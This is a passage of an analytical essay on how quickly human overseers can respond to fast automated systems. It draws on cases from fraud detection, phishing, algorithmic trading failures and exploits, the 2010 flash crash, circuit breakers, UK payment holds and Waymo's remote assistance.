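| Discord's Osprey (December 2025) | Minutes | About 400 million actions a day |

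The operators reported these times themselves, and the times exclude the time it takes someone to recognize an attack. They are still plausible, because releasing a rule in these systems means sending a short piece of text to machines that are already running.

Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* says that safety staff can release a rule without help from engineers. This accounts for part of the gain, because the person who spots an attack can also stop it without the delay of a handover.

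Twitter reported that its main measures of spam fell by 40% after it introduced BotMaker, but other changes during the same period could have contributed. Stein and colleagues describe a better test, in which Facebook withheld a response from a small group of the affected users and compared them with the rest, but the people in this group keep receiving the spam.

### Software that helps maintain the rules

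Experts spend a lot of time writing and adjusting rules. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *RIFF*, study programs that try to reduce this work by deriving rules directly from data. But Milo, Novgorodov and Tan (2018), in *Interactive rule refinement for fraud detection*, point out that such rules may miss the reason behind a fraud, and card companies often employ experts to make up for this. A program might propose blocking orders of exactly $49.99 because the thieves happened to use that amount, while an expert might realize that they were abusing a discount on orders under $50. The thieves can switch to $48 immediately, but they still need the discount to make a profit.

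*Rudolf* (2015) describes a system combining the two approaches. As new payments come in, the program proposes changes to the existing rules that would capture all the known frauds and leave out the honest payments. The expert edits the proposals, and the process repeats until the expert is satisfied. Uber's Project RADAR also had people check candidate rules, according to *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop*. Experts in such a system have time to think about a few proposals, which is more manageable than judging a stream of payments.

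FraudFox gives people less to do. It combines scores from several models, and whenever Amazon learns whether an order was fraudulent, it adjusts the weight of each score automatically:

new weights = old weights + aK(z − y).

In this formula, z is 1 for a fraudulent order and 0 for an honest one, and y is FraudFox's earlier estimate of the probability of fraud. K determines how far each weight moves, and a determines how strongly new evidence counts relative to old evidence. If FraudFox gave a fraudulent order a 10% probability of fraud, the error z − y is 0.9, and the scores that pointed toward fraud gain weight.

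Butler and colleagues expect thieves to probe the system and then stay just below the limit at which it investigates. FraudFox therefore learns more from orders near that limit. Each order's influence is

γ = βe^(−αD),

where D is its distance from the limit, β is the influence of an order exactly on the limit, and α determines how quickly the influence fades with distance. If thieves gather just under the limit, their orders count the most as soon as Amazon confirms the fraud.

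FraudFox also accounts for how many investigators are available. It calculates many settings in advance and keeps those with the best trade-offs between the number of investigations and the amount of fraud caught. When the number of investigators changes, Amazon can switch to another saved setting without searching for a new one.

The evidence that FraudFox works is encouraging but thin. In a test on artificial data, Butler and colleagues combined a nearly perfect score with a nearly useless one, then switched which score was nearly perfect without warning. FraudFox recovered, and recovered faster when it gave less weight to old data. Their graph of the live system at Amazon shows visibly lower losses with FraudFox, but they do not say how much money it saved.

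Automatic reweighting also works only if at least one of the existing scores reacts to the attack. If none responds to gift-card orders from old accounts, no set of weights will separate the thieves' orders from honest ones. Somebody has to notice the pattern and add a new signal, and FraudFox leaves that work to people.

### What a rule costs

Nearly every fraud rule stops some honest customers. If a bank processes 10 million payments a day and a new rule wrongly stops one in 10,000, about 1,000 people have a payment refused each day. Martins and colleagues therefore treat a low rate of false alarms as a fixed requirement, and look for the rules that catch the most fraud while meeting it.

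In a fast attack, waiting for a more accurate rule can do more harm than the false alarms from a less accurate one. Stein and colleagues argue that a false-alarm rate of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. That argument holds only while the attack is growing. After the attack ends, a hastily written rule keeps blocking honest people until someone improves or removes it.

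Many companies seem slow to remove such rules. *ARMS* (2020) describes a program that measures what each rule contributes and searches for a smaller set that performs as well on past transactions. The company decides how to weigh missed fraud against false alarms. At one client, the program matched the original performance with about half of the rules, and at another with about a fifth. The other rules had been using computing time or sending payments to analysts for review, with little or no benefit.

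Removing old rules carries a risk that analysts cannot detect from past transactions. A rule that no longer catches anything may be out of date, or it may still be deterring thieves, who could return to the old trick once the rule is gone. A company could limit this risk by keeping a retired rule running without letting it block anything, so that analysts would see if the old attack came back.

Clutter also makes the system harder to supervise. In December 2025, Discord had 2,288 rules, and an average action triggered about 500 of them. When an honest user complains, an analyst may have to work out which of those 500 caused the problem. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that investigators using Osprey had to read the source code to find out which rules their own organization was running. ROOST set out to address this, among other problems, in that release.

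A rule can also help the attacker, because every blocked attempt shows what no longer works, so Facebook tried to hide its responses. It hid a suspected phisher's messages from the intended victims but left them visible to the phisher, who might continue for some time before noticing.

A shop has more trouble hiding its response, because a thief soon finds out whether a purchase has gone through unless the shop holds the payment. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes how thieves could use many stolen cards to learn which transactions a system considers genuine, though they would lose some cards as the system blocked them. Simple rules are probably the easiest to discover. An analyst can easily check a rule that refuses gift-card orders above $100, but a thief can find that limit with a few test orders.

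### How long an attack lasts

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured how much time defenders have against phishing. They worked with a large financial company whose website phishers often imitated. Many of the fake pages loaded images from the company's servers or sent victims to the real website afterward, so the company's records showed when people had visited the fake pages. The researchers used a year of these records, covering more than 400,000 web addresses.

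On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Anti-phishing organizations detected the attack after nearly nine hours, and by then 63% of the victims had visited the page. Browser warnings then took effect gradually. Two hours after detection, the attacks were less than half as effective as before, and after about seven hours they were less than a tenth as effective.

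The remaining 37% of victims came over the next 12 and a half hours. If they had arrived evenly, a block that stopped every visit from ten minutes after detection would have protected nearly all of them. The same block eight hours after detection would have protected about 13% of all victims, and on the following day it would have protected nobody. Visits probably slowed over time, so the eight-hour block would have protected fewer than 13%.

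Releasing rules in minutes is therefore valuable, but releasing them even faster would save few people, because most of the delay comes before anyone notices the attack. Defenders can shorten that delay only with an earlier sign. Oest and colleagues found one in the company's records, where the first visits to a fake page came about an hour before the first victim's. They believe these early visitors were the attackers testing the page. Their method also identified customers who had visited such pages, and it helped the company protect tens of thousands of accounts.

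The method detected activity on only about 39% of the known websites imitating the company, and attackers can avoid it by hosting copies of the images on their own servers. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that most phishing pages do not load material from the company they imitate. If so, the 21-hour average may not hold for phishing in general.

Analysts who are too late to stop someone from giving away a password can still prevent the loss of money, because it does not happen immediately. Of the identifiable customers who visited a fake page, 7.4% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The transaction came an average of 5.2 days after the visit, though the fastest thieves took less than an hour. In most of these cases, a company that had noticed the visit would have had time to secure the account.

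The average attack is also a poor guide to where most of the harm comes from, because the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. Six of the ten largest campaigns lasted 27 days or more. The largest ran for 259 days and drew about 145,000 visits from known customers. If those visits were spread evenly, stopping the campaign after a week would have prevented 97% of them. Another campaign drew nearly 50,000 visits in a single day, so a response on the second day would have come too late.

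Analysts who learn of an attack from its victims will seldom protect the first victims, but they can limit how long the attack stays profitable. In the largest campaigns, that would often have prevented most of the harm, even if the response took days.

### Attackers who change faster

Lee and colleagues tracked a broader set of 286,237 phishing pages that imitated more than 1,600 brands. They checked each page every 30 minutes after it appeared in an industry database of reported phishing. Half of the pages were gone within about five and a half hours, but the mean was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks. Lee and colleagues measured how long a page stayed online after someone reported it, while Oest and colleagues measured the time between victims' visits, so these figures do not show that phishing attacks have become shorter since the earlier study.

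In the newer figures, Google Safe Browsing, which supplies warnings to several major browsers, listed only 18% of the addresses. Most of those listings came too late, because 84% of the listed pages were already offline by then.

Some attackers also change addresses before the old ones can be blocked. One campaign aimed at Instagram users changed the addresses it sent people to nine times in 24 hours, about once every two hours and 40 minutes. An analyst who noticed each new address immediately and blocked it within minutes could still have stopped most of the visits. Slower signals would have helped little. Facebook's 2011 system updated its simplest counters within 15 milliseconds but needed up to a day to count how many different users had posted a link.

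Lee and colleagues also argue that changing a page's appearance helps it survive. Pages that changed more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for those that changed once. This is weak evidence, because the pages may have changed more often simply because they lasted longer. With one check every half hour, a page has to survive at least 50 hours to show 100 changes.

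Lee and colleagues do not say whether the attackers used AI to make such rapid changes, and an ordinary script can also switch addresses. ROOST, which supplies Bluesky's defenses, says that Bluesky expects a greater volume and complexity of abuse in an "AI-driven world", but gives no measurement of how fast attackers now change tactics.

AI is still likely to speed attackers up, since a language model can reword a message or redesign a fake page in seconds. How much this helps depends on what was slowing the attacker down. Rewording gets past a rule that looks for certain phrases, but it does not provide old accounts, stolen cards or new internet addresses. Rules that target those should therefore hold up better.

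AI may cause more trouble before analysts have written any rule. Analysts often recognize an attack because several complaints look alike. If AI words the message differently for each victim, analysts may take much longer to realize that 20 complaints are about the same attack.

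## When losses come faster than people can act

Phishing campaigns last for hours or weeks, so analysts often have time to write a rule that prevents some of the harm. Automated trading systems can lose far more money in less time, and competition gives their owners a reason to remove the people who might intervene.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some steps get faster. If a share h of the original time stays the same and the rest shrinks to nothing, the whole process becomes only

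1/h

times as fast. Suppose a person has to approve each decision of a trading system and accounts for half of its delay. However good the computers get, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Branwen calls this a "crippling disadvantage" in high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react first.

The person's share of the delay can be much more than half. If a program decides in a thousandth of a second and a person needs one second to approve, the person accounts for 99.9% of the delay. An infinitely fast program would save only 0.1% of the time, while removing the person would make the system about 1,000 times as fast. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as the machines improve. Branwen adds that a firm may accept a replacement that is worse than the person in other ways, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

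However, under Amdahl's law, a step limits speed only if the process has to wait for it. A supervisor who watches the trades and stops the system when something looks wrong doesn't delay any of them. Drexler's distinction between taking part in a process and monitoring it allows the same reply, since a firm can keep a supervisor without slowing its trades if it stops requiring approval in advance.

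Stopping an exploited system does not undo what it did before the supervisor reacted. If an exploited program makes 100 trades a second and loses $1 on each, it loses $6,000 in the minute a supervisor takes to stop it. A program ten times as fast loses $60,000 in the same minute.

So the reply to Branwen works when the window is longer than the supervisor's response time. The ratio of the two varies enormously.

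### A pricing program that lost money for months

Timber Hill, a firm specializing in automated trading, ran a program on the Oslo stock exchange that offered to buy and sell certain shares throughout the day. The firm aimed to profit from the difference between the program's buying and selling prices. Two Norwegian day traders, who did not know each other, noticed that the program moved both prices after every trade, even a trade of only a few shares.

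The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how the traders bought a fairly large block of shares, pushed the program's prices up with several small purchases, and sold everything back to it at a profit. They also did the same in reverse. Each round usually took a few minutes. According to Information Age, one of the traders told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" after he had traded against it a few times.

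The charges covered 72 rounds between November 21, 2007 and March 31, 2008. The two men made about 400,000 kroner before fees, or roughly $75,000 at the time. They sometimes lost money on a round, but on average they gained about 5,500 kroner per round.

The exchange noticed the pattern before Timber Hill took any action that appears in the court record. Its surveillance system raised several automatic alarms from December onward, and the staff discussed the pattern repeatedly. In February they assigned someone to investigate. On March 14, the price of one of the shares swung so much that the head of surveillance suspended trading in it. The charges against one of the traders cover another 17 days after that, so the suspension did not end the exploitation.

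Investigators had a fairly clear pattern to follow. In *Robotsaken*, a presentation to investment firms, Falkenberg Kjøde (2010) explains that the same three exchange members took part in every case and usually accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading. The exchange examined well over 100 instances. A manager at the bank DnB NOR also contacted the exchange several times because the price swings were affecting the bank's own products.

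Timber Hill's staff may have taken so long because they did not discover the program's error. Judge Tønder argued in a dissenting opinion that a person who traded like the program would soon have realized that it was a way to lose money, but the program carried on. Losses of 5,500 kroner a round would also have been hard to pick out of a large firm's results. Alternatively, the error may not have been worth fixing. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, observed that a firm may reasonably accept some losses of this kind if better programming would cost more.

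The shares traded so rarely that few other buyers and sellers interfered with the scheme, and a person checking the program's price changes would have had minutes to notice something odd. Amdahl's law therefore explains little about this case. Leaving the program alone probably benefited Timber Hill more by saving wages than by speeding up trades. Even if competition had ruled out approving each trade, someone could have reviewed the day's trades every evening.

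In October 2010 the Oslo District Court convicted both traders of market manipulation, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in May 2012 by three votes to two.

All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades met the law's definition of manipulation, a point the prosecutor stresses in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012). But the majority decided, with some doubt, that the law was not meant to punish them. The traders had acted openly and done little harm to the wider market, and Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way. The two dissenters thought that anyone who found such a flaw should tell the regulator instead of using it until they were caught.

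### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On the morning of August 1, 2012, a fault in its own software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Nobody had attacked the firm, but the case is useful for studying how people respond to a fast loss because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reconstructed the morning in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

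The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an update to the program that sent Knight's customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off the old function, which kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

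The first sign had come at 8:01, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 emails naming the program and an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to fix the server before it could do any damage.

At the open, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, and at the morning's average pace, unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million every second. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm when the account passed it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

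They then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to stop the losses, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a natural guess, since that code was what had changed, but the old function then started running on those servers too, and the system sent out even more orders.

Knight's staff noticed the problem within minutes and spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. They could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the program from the market, even before they knew what was wrong. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

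Branwen mentions Knight as an unsurprising result of competition, because no high-frequency firm could put many people in its loops and stay profitable. The SEC's findings only partly fit this explanation. People were watching, but they had trouble because they lacked usable information and instructions. Two of the measures the SEC thought could have prevented the loss, a second technician checking the installation and a procedure for acting on the emails, would not have delayed any trades. The SEC also faulted Knight for not checking orders immediately before sending them, a step that could have added a small delay.

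Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data to set prices. It fixed that system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and in August 2012 it lost the same amount every 44 seconds on average.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The fastest of the three cases took place on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. The network adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and participants called validators take turns proposing the next block. Many pending transactions are public, so some traders run bots that search them for large purchases. When a bot finds one, it buys just before the customer does, which raises the price the customer pays, and sells just afterward.

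On April 3, 2023, an attacker used this habit against several of the bots. *Post mortem* (2023), by Flashbots, which maintained the software involved, explains that the attacker was the validator for the block in question. The attacker offered trades designed to make the bots commit large sums, then used a flaw in the software to interfere with their trades before they became final. Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors later said about $25 million.

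The bots therefore had two weaknesses. They responded predictably to an attractive trade, and they relied on other people's software to keep their own trades safe. Either weakness alone would have been much less useful to the attacker.

The attack was over in 12 seconds, so even an owner watching the trades would have had almost no chance to understand them and withdraw the money. A pseudonymous Twitter user first identified the incident, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Validator Goes Rogue, Frontruns MEV Bots for $25M* (2023), and developers had released a patch by the following morning. The patch protected other bots from the same attack but could not recover the money.

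The repair had side effects. The patched software held back a block's transactions until it had successfully sent the block to the network, and then waited another second for safety. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) report that developers released five patches in the days after the attack. Together with existing delays and the behavior of some validators, these caused brief instability on April 6, when the network discarded more blocks than usual. Flashbots also acknowledged in its *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) that the fix had slowed the software. The harm was small compared with Knight's failed repair, but in both cases hurried changes to a live system created a new problem.

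In May 2024, American prosecutors charged brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and other crimes over the trades. A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on November 16, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she did so because prosecutors had not shown that the brothers made any material misrepresentation when they exploited the software bug, and because the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such trades. Clarke added that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke some other law.

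Pearl (2026) reports in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* that only one of the three parties apparently behind the bots came forward as a victim. Because the Norwegian and American cases were decided under different laws, they don't establish that exploiting a trading program is generally legal. But both ended in acquittals more than three years after the trades, so a firm that cannot stop an exploit in time would be unwise to rely on a court to undo the loss.

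### Putting the window next to the response

Comparing the cases requires an assumption about how much each firm could afford to lose. The table uses 1 million kroner for Timber Hill, which lost about 3,000 kroner a day. It gives two windows for Knight, one from the first email to the market open and one from the open until the firm had lost $7.5 million, an amount it had survived losing before.

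| Case | Window | Time people took | Window divided by response time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill | About 11 months | About 3½ months, from the first alarms to the last charged trade | About 3 | About 400,000 kroner |
| Knight, from the first email | 89 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes | 0.66 | More than $460 million |
| Knight, from the market open | 44 seconds | 45 minutes | 0.016 | The same $460 million |
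| Ethereum bots | At most 12 seconds | About a day, until the patch | About 0.0001 | $20–25 million |

The two figures for Knight show how much an earlier sign can help an overseer. The staff worked at the same speed in both rows, but the emails made the ratio about 40 times as high. Without the emails, the staff would have had to find and fix the fault in about a minute to get the same improvement.

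A low ratio does not necessarily mean a large loss. Knight lost about 20 times as much as the bots, although its staff had far more time to respond. The attacker could take only what the bots had committed to those trades, while Knight's program kept buying and selling until someone stopped it.

### Market events shorter than a second

Some price movements begin and end before a person could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They included only events in which the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that the king is in danger.

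The number of events rose sharply at durations too short for people to react. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that markets work differently at that speed, with groups of competing algorithms interacting and no human able to intervene.

The number of these events is better established than their cause. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied similar events in the most volatile months of the same period and attributed them to market rules. American rules allowed a trader to send an order that an exchange would fill at once, without first checking for better prices elsewhere. A large order of this kind can use up all the offers on one exchange and move the price many times within a fraction of a second. In their account, one such order may cause a sudden crash without algorithms exploiting one another.

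The cost of such an event is also easy to overestimate. Someone who sold 1,000 shares worth $50 each at the bottom of a 0.8% dip would lose $400. A person cannot prevent that loss, but a firm can usually afford it. The danger is greater if an opponent can cause the dip at will, because the firm then loses $400 again and again. The overseer then has to stop the repetition, and has much more time to do that than to stop a single dip.

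Manipulating a price for one second can be enough to make a profit. Norway's Supreme Court describes a European case in which a trader held a share price at an artificially low €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that time. The price soon settled at €80.15, leaving the trader about €31,000 ahead within minutes. No supervisor could have intervened during that second. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2011 that an artificial price can count as manipulation however briefly it lasts, so authorities can at least pursue such trades afterward.

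### The weeks before the strike

The US Justice Department's announcement of charges against the Peraire-Bueno brothers described a scheme "plotted for months and executed in seconds", PYMNTS reported. The acquittal does not change the timing of the steps that Flashbots had traced on the public record. It found that the attacker registered as a validator on March 16, 2023, 18 days before the attack. That lead time was about 130,000 times as long as the 12 seconds in which the bots lost their money.

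Those 18 days would have given an overseer little warning, because honest participants register as validators too. The bait trades were far more suspicious, but the attacker offered them only when the attack was ready. An overseer would therefore have had only seconds to act after the first sign that a reasonable person could have recognized.

Examining the software would have been a better use of people's time than watching for an attacker. The flaw was in open-source code that anyone could read, and most versions of the software shared it. After the attack, developers looked more closely and found a related weakness in the software's timing. This suggests that people can find such flaws through slow, careful work, though the attack made it easier by showing them where to look. The bots' owners could also have decided how much money a bot could risk on one tempting trade in advance, when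 they had more than 12 seconds to think about it.

Knight had even more time to find its error. It began installing the new code on July 27, five days before the loss, and a second technician could have compared the eight servers on any of those days. The old function had been unused for nine years. In 2005, Knight moved the code that controlled when the function stopped, without testing whether the function still worked. A careful review at any point in the next seven years could have revealed the problem.

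The traders who exploited Timber Hill's program learned how it behaved by trading with it, so their preparation was hardly separate from the exploitation. But someone who reviewed a week of the program's trades would have seen the same sequence several times, in which it bought back shares at a higher price than it had sold them for.

The slowdown described by Amdahl's law does not apply to inspecting a program's code, because the program does not have to wait for the inspection. A firm can take a month to inspect a program that trades in microseconds without slowing its trades. Competition may still discourage inspection, since reviews cost money and delay new versions.

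Inspection is also harder than responding to an alarm, because reviewers have to find a weakness before anything has gone wrong. Anyone who compared Knight's servers could easily have found the missing code, but finding a weakness like KataGo's trouble with rings takes a dedicated search.

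## Stops, delays and limits set in advance

A firm can limit the damage from a weakness it has not found by setting the system to pause whenever something measurable happens, such as a sudden fall in price or an unusual payment. Staff use the pause to work out what is going on. People can keep some authority over events that are too fast for them to follow, because they have made part of the decision in advance.

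An automatic pause splits the overseer's task in two. The trigger has to act before the loss,

t(trigger) < W,

and people have to do their part before the pause ends,

t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(intervene) < P,

where P is the length of the pause. Software can meet the first condition within milliseconds if somebody has chosen the right trigger. The second depends on P, which ranges from five seconds on a futures exchange to several days at a bank.

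### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading volume rose.

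By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' remaining orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The market was then vulnerable to a chain reaction. Many traders place stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. When there are few buyers, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

The exchange's records show this happening within about a second. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) reports that a stop order for 150 contracts took the price from 1062 to 1060.25. That set off further stop orders, which took the price to 1059. There, another order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1056. More would have followed, but the exchange's software was set to pause trading if stop orders moved the price by six points, or about half a percent. At 2:45:28 it paused the E-mini for five seconds.

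During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none. It then reopened the market with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and the price rose by more than 40 points within three minutes.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, although one episode can't prove it. Duffy gives the pause much of the credit, but he was executive chairman of the company that owned the exchange. He also notes that the price of a fund tracking the same index turned around at about the same moment, and the stock market had no pause of this kind. That comparison isn't strong evidence either, because traders who buy in one market and sell in the other keep the two prices close together.

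In those five seconds, a trader might have canceled an order or decided to buy, but could hardly have found out who was selling and why. Most of the human judgment had come earlier, when the exchange's staff settled on six points and five seconds. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Some pauses are now longer. Trading in stock index futures stops for two minutes if they move by more than 3.5% within an hour overnight, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

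Other safeguards worked less well that afternoon. The threshold for halting the whole stock market varied by time of day. At that hour it was a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell just under 10%, so trading continued. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in some individual shares, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges. It paused trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, and less than two minutes later Accenture shares sold elsewhere for one cent each. According to the official report, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

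Duffy blames the lack of coordination between exchanges. This explanation fits Accenture but not the manufacturer 3M, another of his examples. The New York exchange paused 3M's shares too late, almost five minutes after they reached their lowest price.

### Kill switches and live alerts

An exchange's pause may not help a firm whose program is losing money at ordinary prices. Firms therefore need their own stops, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have several.

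The best-known control is the kill switch, which must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that staff can stop one program and leave the rest running. Knight Capital's staff had no quick way to trace their losses to a source like this.

The regulation also requires live monitoring during trading hours, with alerts no more than five seconds after the event. A companion regulation for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, justifies that limit on the grounds that alerts must come as close to instantly as technology allows to be effective. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team must do the monitoring. The risk team does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The firm must also test its contact arrangements,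 so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

At Knight's average rate of loss, waiting five seconds for an alert would have cost about $850,000. Most of the danger comes after the alert, and the regulation is vaguer about that period. It requires staff to respond "in a timely manner" and the firm to act as soon as possible.

One of the required devices counts how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a set number, automatically disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on. This suits the problem of exploitation unusually well, because an exploiter usually has to repeat the trick to profit from it. Once the limit is reached, the system also stays off while staff are confused or out of reach, whereas a program with only a kill switch keeps trading until someone decides to stop it.

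A firm that uses a kill switch after a million mistaken purchases still owns the shares and has to sell them, possibly at a loss. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their holdings after a shutdown and to test those plans every year.

The regulation also requires the firm to have a separate surveillance system for market manipulation. Its alerts can arrive as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if some of the work is manual. The system examines trading by the firm and its clients to catch manipulators who use the firm's own systems, so it may well miss an outsider who is exploiting the firm's program from the other side of each trade.

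### Holding a suspicious payment

Banks can give people much more time. British banks used to have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer, for a maximum of four days, according to MoneyWeek's *Banks given additional 72 hours to investigate suspicious payments*.

A bank may use the extra time only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It must also need the time to make inquiries with the customer or another relevant party, and the delay may last no longer than necessary.

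The customer does part of the human checking here. In many scams the victim believes a false story and sends the money willingly, so the bank sees the right person using the right password. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes the aim of the hold as giving banks time to "break the spell". A victim who would have confirmed the payment on the spot may reconsider after a night's sleep and a call from the bank. The hold fails if the victim still insists, or if the payment looks so normal that the bank finds no grounds for suspicion on the first day.

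Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on how many honest payments it delays. Let p be the share of held payments that are fraudulent, h the chance that a hold prevents the loss, L the size of the loss, and c the cost of delaying an honest payment. By the same reasoning as for overruling a chess engine, holding pays when

p·h·L > (1 − p)·c, or p > c / (hL + c).

If a fraud would cost £5,000, a hold has a 50% chance of preventing it, and delaying an honest payment costs £5, then holding payments saves more than it costs when more than about 0.2% of them are fraudulent. At that rate, 10,000 held payments would include 20 frauds. Preventing ten of them would save £50,000, and delaying the 9,980 honest payments would cost £49,900.

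| Loss from one fraud | Chance that a hold prevents it | Cost of delaying an honest payment | Share of fraud at which holding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 50% | £5 | 0.2% |
| £5,000 | 5% | £5 | 2% |
| £5,000 | 50% | £50 | 2% |
| £200 | 50% | £5 | 4.8% |

The second row could describe a scam whose victims nearly always insist on paying. Even then, holding payments is worthwhile if one in 50 held payments is fraudulent.

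For payments, there is a fairly strong reply to the usual objection that devices like this cause false stops. The threshold for a delay is low because an honest payment still goes through later, whereas a refusal might lose the customer a purchase. The £5 is an average, however, and a delay can cost far more to somebody who has to pay for a house that afternoon. Banks bear part of that cost because they are liable for interest or charges that result from a delay, according to Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected*, which was written about the draft rules. They also have to tell the customer why the payment is delayed and how to get it released.

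The calculation leaves out the work of the bank's staff. If an investigation takes 20 minutes and costs the bank £10, the break-even share rises from 0.2% to about 0.6%. Investigating 10,000 payments would take more than 3,300 hours. If the payments all arrived together, the bank would need about 140 people working eight-hour days to finish within 72 hours.

British banks need reasonable grounds for suspicion to hold a payment. A one-in-500 chance of fraud would hardly meet that standard, so they presumably cannot hold every payment for which the expected benefits of a hold outweigh the drawbacks.

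### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's driverless taxis use a different kind of pause. When a car is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a human agent in a remote center. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

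One agent for every 43 cars may be plenty if the cars rarely ask and do so at different times. In general, if cars send λ requests a minute and each takes an agent s minutes, then k agents can keep up only if

λs < k.

Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so that 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asked for help once an hour, the agents would receive 50 requests a minute and be idle most of the time. If 1,500 cars asked at the same moment, clearing the queue would take nearly 11 minutes. A car near the back would wait that long to cross one intersection, and might have to queue again at the next.

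Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. The cars had managed well at first, according to a Waymo director quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, but the trouble grew as the outage lasted into the evening.

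The company had designed these checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each request was sensible alone, but the same uncertainty affected all the cars, so their requests arrived together. Staffing for an average day gives little protection against such a surge.

City dispatchers trying to report the problem also faced a queue, so Waymo's staff were hard to reach when the city most needed them. The dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in at least one case waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

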